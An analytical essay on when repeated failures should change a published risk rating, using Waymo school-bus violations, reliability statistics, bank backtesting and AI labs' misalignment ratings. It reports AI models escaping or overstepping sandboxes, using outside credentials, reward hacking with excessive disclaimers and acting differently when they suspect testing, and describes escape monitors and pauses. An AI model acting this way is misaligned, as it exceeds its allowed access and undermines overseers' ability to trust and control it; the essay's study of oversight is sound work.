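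Education Week (2026) reported that Austin had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026. If there were about 14 school weeks up to December 1 and six afterwards, the pace had slowed from more than one incident a week to one every two weeks. If the underlying weekly rate had not changed, chance would have produced a drop at least this large about 5% of the time. The update therefore probably helped, but it had not stopped the violations.

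One of the later violations had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers are not a very high standard for comparison. The investigation is not finished, but the update may have worked as Waymo described without correcting the system as a whole.

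In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's filing as citing "a large number of reported incidents", but notes that the total is not public.

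Most of the violations came after the repair, so it did not end them, but the rate may still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and perhaps eight months of school followed. If Waymo's cars met the same number of school buses each month, and the repair cut the violation rate to a third, 57% of the violations would still have come after it. If the fleet met more buses in the later months, that share would be higher.

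NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and the date and software version of each incident. With those figures, the agency could compare violations per encounter before and after the update.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If the rate in Austin had stayed constant from December, the chance that three citations would fall in the first six school weeks and none in, say, 20 weeks after March would be about 1%. Something had probably changed by then, perhaps a later update, the work of the remote staff or the way districts report violations. Violations could also have occurred without citations, since somebody has to record each one.

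Austin's school district had asked Waymo to suspend service while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. After a later problem on freeways, however, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to a recall report filed with NHTSA (2026). It began updating the software on June 16 and began resuming freeway trips on June 25. A restriction like this reduces exposure while nobody knows whether a repair works.

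### How much credit a repair earns

Reliability-growth models estimate the effect of repairs from the spacing of failures. Engineers use them for products that they test, repair and test again. In one common version, the expected number of failures in the first t uses is

c × t^β

where c sets the overall level. If β is 1, failures keep coming at the same rate and the repairs have achieved nothing. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. After n failures in T uses, the estimate of β is n divided by the sum of ln(T/tᵢ), where tᵢ is the point at which failure i occurred. The estimated current failure rate is β × n/T.

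Suppose the assistant fails after 20,000, 90,000, 200,000, 450,000 and 800,000 uses, and its developer makes a repair after each failure. After a million uses, the estimate of β is 5/8.95, or 0.56, and the current rate is 2.8 failures per million uses. That is lower than the average of five per million but still well above the rating of one per million. If the trend continued, the rate would reach one per million after about 10 million uses. The evidence of improvement is not conclusive, because failures would slow down at least this much about 6% of the time even if no repair had any effect.

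These models lower the estimated failure rate gradually after a repair because they do not assume that the repair worked, even if the developer says it did. They also assume a smooth trend. A release that suddenly introduces a new fault, like Waymo's in August 2025, would break that trend, and the estimate would take time to reflect it.

Evaluators can be stricter and treat the repaired system as a new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little a clean record then supports. If evaluators begin with almost no knowledge of the failure rate λ, and the system completes t uses without failure, their belief about λ has the density t × e^(−tλ). The chance of surviving s more uses at a given rate is e^(−sλ). Averaging this over all possible rates gives

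P(s more uses without failure) = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so a system that has worked for a certain time has only about an even chance of working for as long again.

| Uses without failure since the repair | Chance that the next 100,000 are clean | Chance that the next million are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 million | 91% | 50% |
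| 10 million | 99% | 91% |

If the developer repeats the original test of 3,000 trials after a repair and finds no failures, the assistant still has only a 0.3% chance of completing a million uses without a failure. It would need a million failure-free uses before the evaluators' expected failure rate returned to one per million.

Developers can reasonably object that they know more than this. They may have reproduced the failure, found the faulty component and shown that replacing it stops the failure. Conservative Bayesian inference lets evaluators use such knowledge without inventing a complete prior. Evaluators state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate what follows under the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

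Suppose the evaluators can defend a probability θ that the repair has eliminated the failure entirely. They say nothing about the failure rate if it hasn't. Write r for the expected number of failures per million uses in that case. After a million clean uses, the chance that the next million will also be clean is

[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−2r)] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−r)]

A very high r would probably have produced failures already, and a very low r would probably produce none in the next million uses, so the r that gives the lowest probability of no failures lies between them. For θ = 90%, it is about 0.72 failures per million uses, and the formula gives a 97.4% probability of no failures in the next million. The evaluators can claim at least that probability whatever the true value of r.

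| Confidence that the repair is complete | Minimum chance of a clean next million, before any use | After a million clean uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.7% |

A clean record and a good argument for the repair therefore support much more together than either does alone. But the guaranteed chance that the failure will never return cannot rise above θ, however many clean uses follow, because an incomplete repair might have left a fault too rare to have appeared yet. A claim of permanent safety still depends on the argument for the repair.

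All these figures assume that uses are independent and conditions stay the same, and they depend on an accurate estimate of θ. AECL could not have defended a high value of θ in September 1985, since it had never reproduced the Hamilton malfunction. A developer's past repairs offer one check on the estimate. If seven of its last ten supposedly complete repairs had held, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next one about a 67% chance of holding, before considering the evidence for that particular repair.

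### From 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox tests

Evaluators should sometimes give substantial credit for changes, as Anthropic's newer models show. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Even if each model had faced only 100 scenarios, chance could not plausibly explain such a large drop. Applying the old figure to the new model would ignore strong evidence of improvement on this test.

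Repairing flawed training environments could also improve behaviour well beyond a single test. Anthropic thinks that flawed training tasks, especially those that reward cheating or are impossible without it, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of them for problems, and reinstated those only after repairs. After it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, the model misbehaved more severely in simulations than it had before. However, this experiment does not establish why Mythos 5.2 did better than Mythos 5.

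The opposing argument is that a repair may only teach the model to pass the test. While training an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that it was exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. This could raise its reward without making it more honest, and Anthropic undid three days of training. Similarly, a model could learn to leave credentials alone in familiar sandbox tests and still overstep in other ways, much as a classifier updated after one jailbreak may miss the next. An external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1, which came between Mythos Preview and the model discussed here, exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

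Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voices suspicion that it is being tested. If suspicion prevented all failures in a share s of the sandbox scenarios, its failure rate in the others would be 3.1%/(1 − s). With s at 43%, the figure cheema cites for test awareness in Anthropic's audits, that rate would be 5.4%, still far below 39%. Suspicion could account for the whole improvement only if it suppressed misbehaviour in about 92% of scenarios and had no such effect on Mythos 5. That seems unlikely, but the audits used different scenarios, so the 43% may not apply.

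Anthropic has also added barriers that do not depend on the model's inclinations. During its internal cybersecurity evaluations, a classifier now monitors for escape attempts, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests into stronger isolation. If a model tried to escape in 3.1% of runs and the barriers independently stopped 99% of attempts, about 1 run in 3,200 would end in an escape. But the barriers might fail together. In August, Anthropic was still correcting sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used, although none had led to a breach of outside systems.

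Evaluators could check whether the improvement extends beyond the original test by having people who have not seen the old scenarios write new ones, then running both models on them. If Mythos 5 oversteps in about 39% of the new scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in about 3%, the improvement extends to them. If Mythos 5.2 oversteps almost as often as Mythos 5, the repair was mostly specific to the original scenarios.

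## How many repeats should change a published risk rating

Evaluators should decide how many failures would make them withdraw a rating, preferably before any occur. Reacting to every failure will often lead them to withdraw ratings that were right, but waiting for a full explanation may leave a wrong rating in place for months. Bank regulators have used a fixed rule for a similar decision since the 1990s.

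### Counting a bank's bad days

A large bank's risk model produces a daily loss limit that trading losses should exceed on only 1 day in 100. A year has about 250 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate limit about 2.5 times a year. Backtesting checks the model against how often losses actually exceeded the limit.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, published a backtesting scheme in 1996. A bank with up to four exceedances in 250 days passes. With five to nine, it has to hold more capital against trading losses. The original rules set this capital at a multiple of the bank's own risk estimate. The multiple rose from 3 to 3.4 at five exceedances, 3.85 at nine, and 4 at ten or more, when regulators also presumed that the model was faulty.

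The table shows how often a bank would get each result if exceedances were independent.

| True frequency of exceedances | Four or fewer | Five to nine | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days (accurate model) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 4% | 3% | 43% | 54% |

Ten exceedances are strong evidence of a faulty model, because an accurate one would produce that many about once in 4,000 years. But a year of data reveals only large errors. A bank whose losses exceed the limit twice as often as they should still passes 44% of the time. Regulators would need about five years of data to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubled rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

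The economist Paul Kupiec's test, from 1995, compares how probable the count is at the promised rate with how probable it is at the observed rate. For k exceedances in n days and a promised rate p, it calculates

LR = 2 × [k × ln(k/(np)) + (n − k) × ln((n − k)/(n(1 − p)))]

If the promised rate is right and the record is long, LR will exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. Over 250 days, six exceedances give an LR of 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so the test rejects the model at seven or more. If the true rate were double the promised one, the test would detect this only 24% of the time.

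Neither the Basel count nor Kupiec's test depends on when the exceedances happened. Peter Christoffersen added a test for clustering, which compares the chance of an exceedance the day after another exceedance with the chance after an ordinary day. Suppose a bank has four exceedances in a year, all on consecutive days. It passes on the count. But three of the four exceedances were followed by another the next day, compared with 1 of 245 ordinary days, and Christoffersen's statistic is 23, far above the same cutoff of 3.84. The bank's model probably failed to adjust when markets became more dangerous.

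The Basel thresholds would work almost unchanged for the hypothetical assistant rated at one failure per million uses. In 2.5 million uses it should fail 2.5 times on average, so five failures could prompt a review and ten could lead evaluators to withdraw the rating. Reliably detecting a doubled failure rate would take about 12 million uses.

Evaluators cannot use the scheme directly for catastrophes. Bank regulators judge a risk model by counting moderately bad days, which happen often enough to count, instead of waiting for banks to collapse. AI companies could similarly count models' attempts to leave a sandbox, but they would still need an argument linking those attempts to catastrophic harm.

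### Frequent checks and long watch lists

Regulators test a bank over a fixed number of days, but people following AI failures tend to recalculate after each new incident. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the assistant's rating is right, and its evaluators run a Poisson test at the 5% level after every failure. The chance of a false alarm is 5% at the first failure, and the chance of at least one false alarm by the fifth failure is about 14%. If they continue indefinitely, they are certain to reject the correct rating.

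Long watch lists cause a similar problem. If evaluators track 200 accurate ratings and test each once at the 5% level, they should expect about ten false alarms.

Statisticians have designed sequential tests for data that people examine repeatedly. Some use e-values, which are numbers calculated from the data that are never negative and average at most 1 if the rating is right. An e-value works like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the rating at odds that would be fair if the rating were right. If the rating is right, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long they play. Evaluators who withdraw a rating only when the e-value reaches 20 therefore have at most a 5% chance of ever withdrawing a correct one, no matter how often they check.

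For the assistant, evaluators might decide before release to bet on a rate of five failures per million uses. After k failures in n million uses, the e-value is

E = 5ᵏ × e^(−4n)

Each failure multiplies it by 5, and each million uses divides it by about 55. Five failures in the first million give 57, which is enough to withdraw the rating. (This is also the Bayes factor between the two rates.)

Evaluators watching 200 ratings can multiply the threshold by 200, to 4,000. The chance of one or more false alarms among the 200 is then at most 5%, even if the results for different ratings are related.

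| Uses so far | Failures needed when watching one rating | Failures needed when watching 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 million | 5 | 8 |
| 5 million | 15 | 18 |

At each of these points, protecting against 200 chances of a false alarm requires only three more failures. Evaluators could still miss a smaller error. If the true rate were two per million, the e-value would tend to shrink over time and might never reach 20. Evaluators can guard against this by averaging the e-values for several alternative rates, since the average is also an e-value.

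Within each rating, however, the guarantee holds only if the failures counted are independent. If 700 agents joined one attack, counting each agent as a failure would multiply the e-value by 5 for every agent, although the attack is closer to one failure than to 700. Evaluators would have to agree beforehand to count each cause once.

### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's published ratings of misalignment risk changed gradually and then moved up a grade.

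| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "very low" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

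The October rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company wrote as practice for later reports. The June rating was "low" in the summary of Anthropic's report on the models and "very low" in the body, until Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. The mismatch was a clerical error, but even a reader who knew all the evidence could not have told which word was right, because no published figure separated the two grades.

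According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, these ratings cover the danger that an AI used inside a powerful organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make later disasters more likely. Anthropic prioritises cases that could greatly increase the danger, for example by making a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. The eight routes to such harm in the August report, which thezvi lists, include sabotaging safety research, a model copying itself to outside computers, and undermining decisions in major governments.

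The eight do not include breaking into an outside organisation during a cybersecurity test, so the summer's breaches were not repeats of the event that Anthropic had rated as very unlikely. However many there were, they could not show by themselves that the rating was wrong, and could only weaken the reasons for it. Anthropic treated them that way in August, when it said that its uncertainty had grown but that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

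The decision was close. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the report with access to internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, the model's published review described the change as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Thezvi argues that the rating should have been at least "low" by the report's own logic, because the report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Thezvi would have chosen "medium", but concedes that nobody has strictly defined these grades.

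Anthropic had not published a rule specifying what number or type of incidents would raise the risk rating. The April update has a section on observations that could change its assessment, but Anthropic wrote there only that many findings could make key parts inapplicable to a later model, and that it would probably redo the analysis for new training runs.

The new rating also had no automatic consequence, such as the higher capital requirement a bank might face. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. When OpenAI announced a pause that month, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had responded to the incidents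 by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly pausing its own, and stopping its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Readers could have learned more about its level of concern from these pauses than from the one-word rating change.

### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI took broader action, announcing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework.

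A rule set in advance may have played a part here. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached that level. But the rule concerned what a model could do, not how often models had misbehaved. OpenAI was also less definite than Fortune, writing only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The company was already rewriting the framework, most of which Axios dates to 2023.

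The next pause followed within weeks. Early coverage, such as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connected the pause with agents that had probed government websites. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report linked it to a separate event on September 20, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI said in its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that the pause ended on October 1. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI had met its condition, because they cannot measure its confidence.

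OpenAI's rules for individual training runs are much more exact, and they don't require a failure to recur before action is taken. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under the safeguards it described in November, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

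The difference in strictness makes sense given the costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the harm from ignoring a real one, and C the cost of stopping needlessly. Stopping is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C/(C + L)

If ignoring a real breach would be 1,000 times as bad as stopping one job needlessly, staff should stop the job when p exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If a needless company-wide pause would be 500 times as bad as needlessly stopping that job, and a pause would prevent the same harm, the company should pause only when p exceeds one third. Reasonable people can therefore agree that an incident justifies stopping a job at once and still be undecided about a general pause.

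OpenAI also wants to justify training in advance with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases, with the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

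A safety case can make a recurrence easier to interpret, because evaluators can look up which claim the failure contradicts. But it tells them how many failures are too many only if it includes a limit. For instance, a case that relies on models staying inside their sandboxes could specify that one confirmed escape suspends the case until someone repairs that part of the argument.

### Numerical triggers or expert judgement

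People who favour numerical triggers argue that outsiders cannot hold a company to a vague promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Vague commitments made it hard to predict what companies would do or tell whether they had kept their word. Much of this vagueness was avoidable, because a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%.

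A trigger also protects companies from reasoning badly under pressure. Thezvi wants them to honour commitments of the form "if X happens, we do Y" even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to exclude it. Expert judgement has also produced weak ratings, such as the one for automated research, which METR (2026) found inadequately supported.

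The argument against using a count to change the rating is that evidence about catastrophic risk is too limited and too varied. In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but still rated it riskier than its predecessors, because it was much more capable and worked with less supervision. A trigger based only on the rate of misbehaviour could have indicated lower risk when the risk was increasing.

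A trigger based on counts would also lead to disputes over what to count. Anthropic's first search found six breaching runs, which would have exceeded a limit of five, but those runs belonged to only three incidents. The trigger would also have come late, because the count of known breaches would have stayed at zero until the company searched its transcripts in July. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained that the earliest breach then known had gone undetected for about three months. A company that faces a penalty at five has less reason to search, so a fair rule would have to specify how thoroughly it must look.

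Experts inside a company can use evidence that they cannot publish. The Next Web reports that Anthropic entirely redacted one incident from its August report, although Mythos 5's review described it as among the most informative about the models' alignment. This is a reason to give the experts' judgement some weight, and also to want outside reviewers who can see the same evidence.

Companies can also rewrite a trigger when a model gets close to it. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. By August it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company acknowledged that its models might significantly help such people, but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold. The change may have been justified, since the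 old wording was loose. But thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can alter the policy behind its risk reports at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust it.

Numerical triggers are better for failures frequent enough to count, provided that someone sets the unit, the exposure and the consequence beforehand. For catastrophic harm, a verbal rating is probably unavoidable, but whoever assigns it could still name the observations that would make them reconsider it. The Basel scheme also combines numbers with judgement. Five to nine exceedances trigger a discussion with the regulator, in which the bank can try to show that it was merely unlucky but bears the burden of proof.
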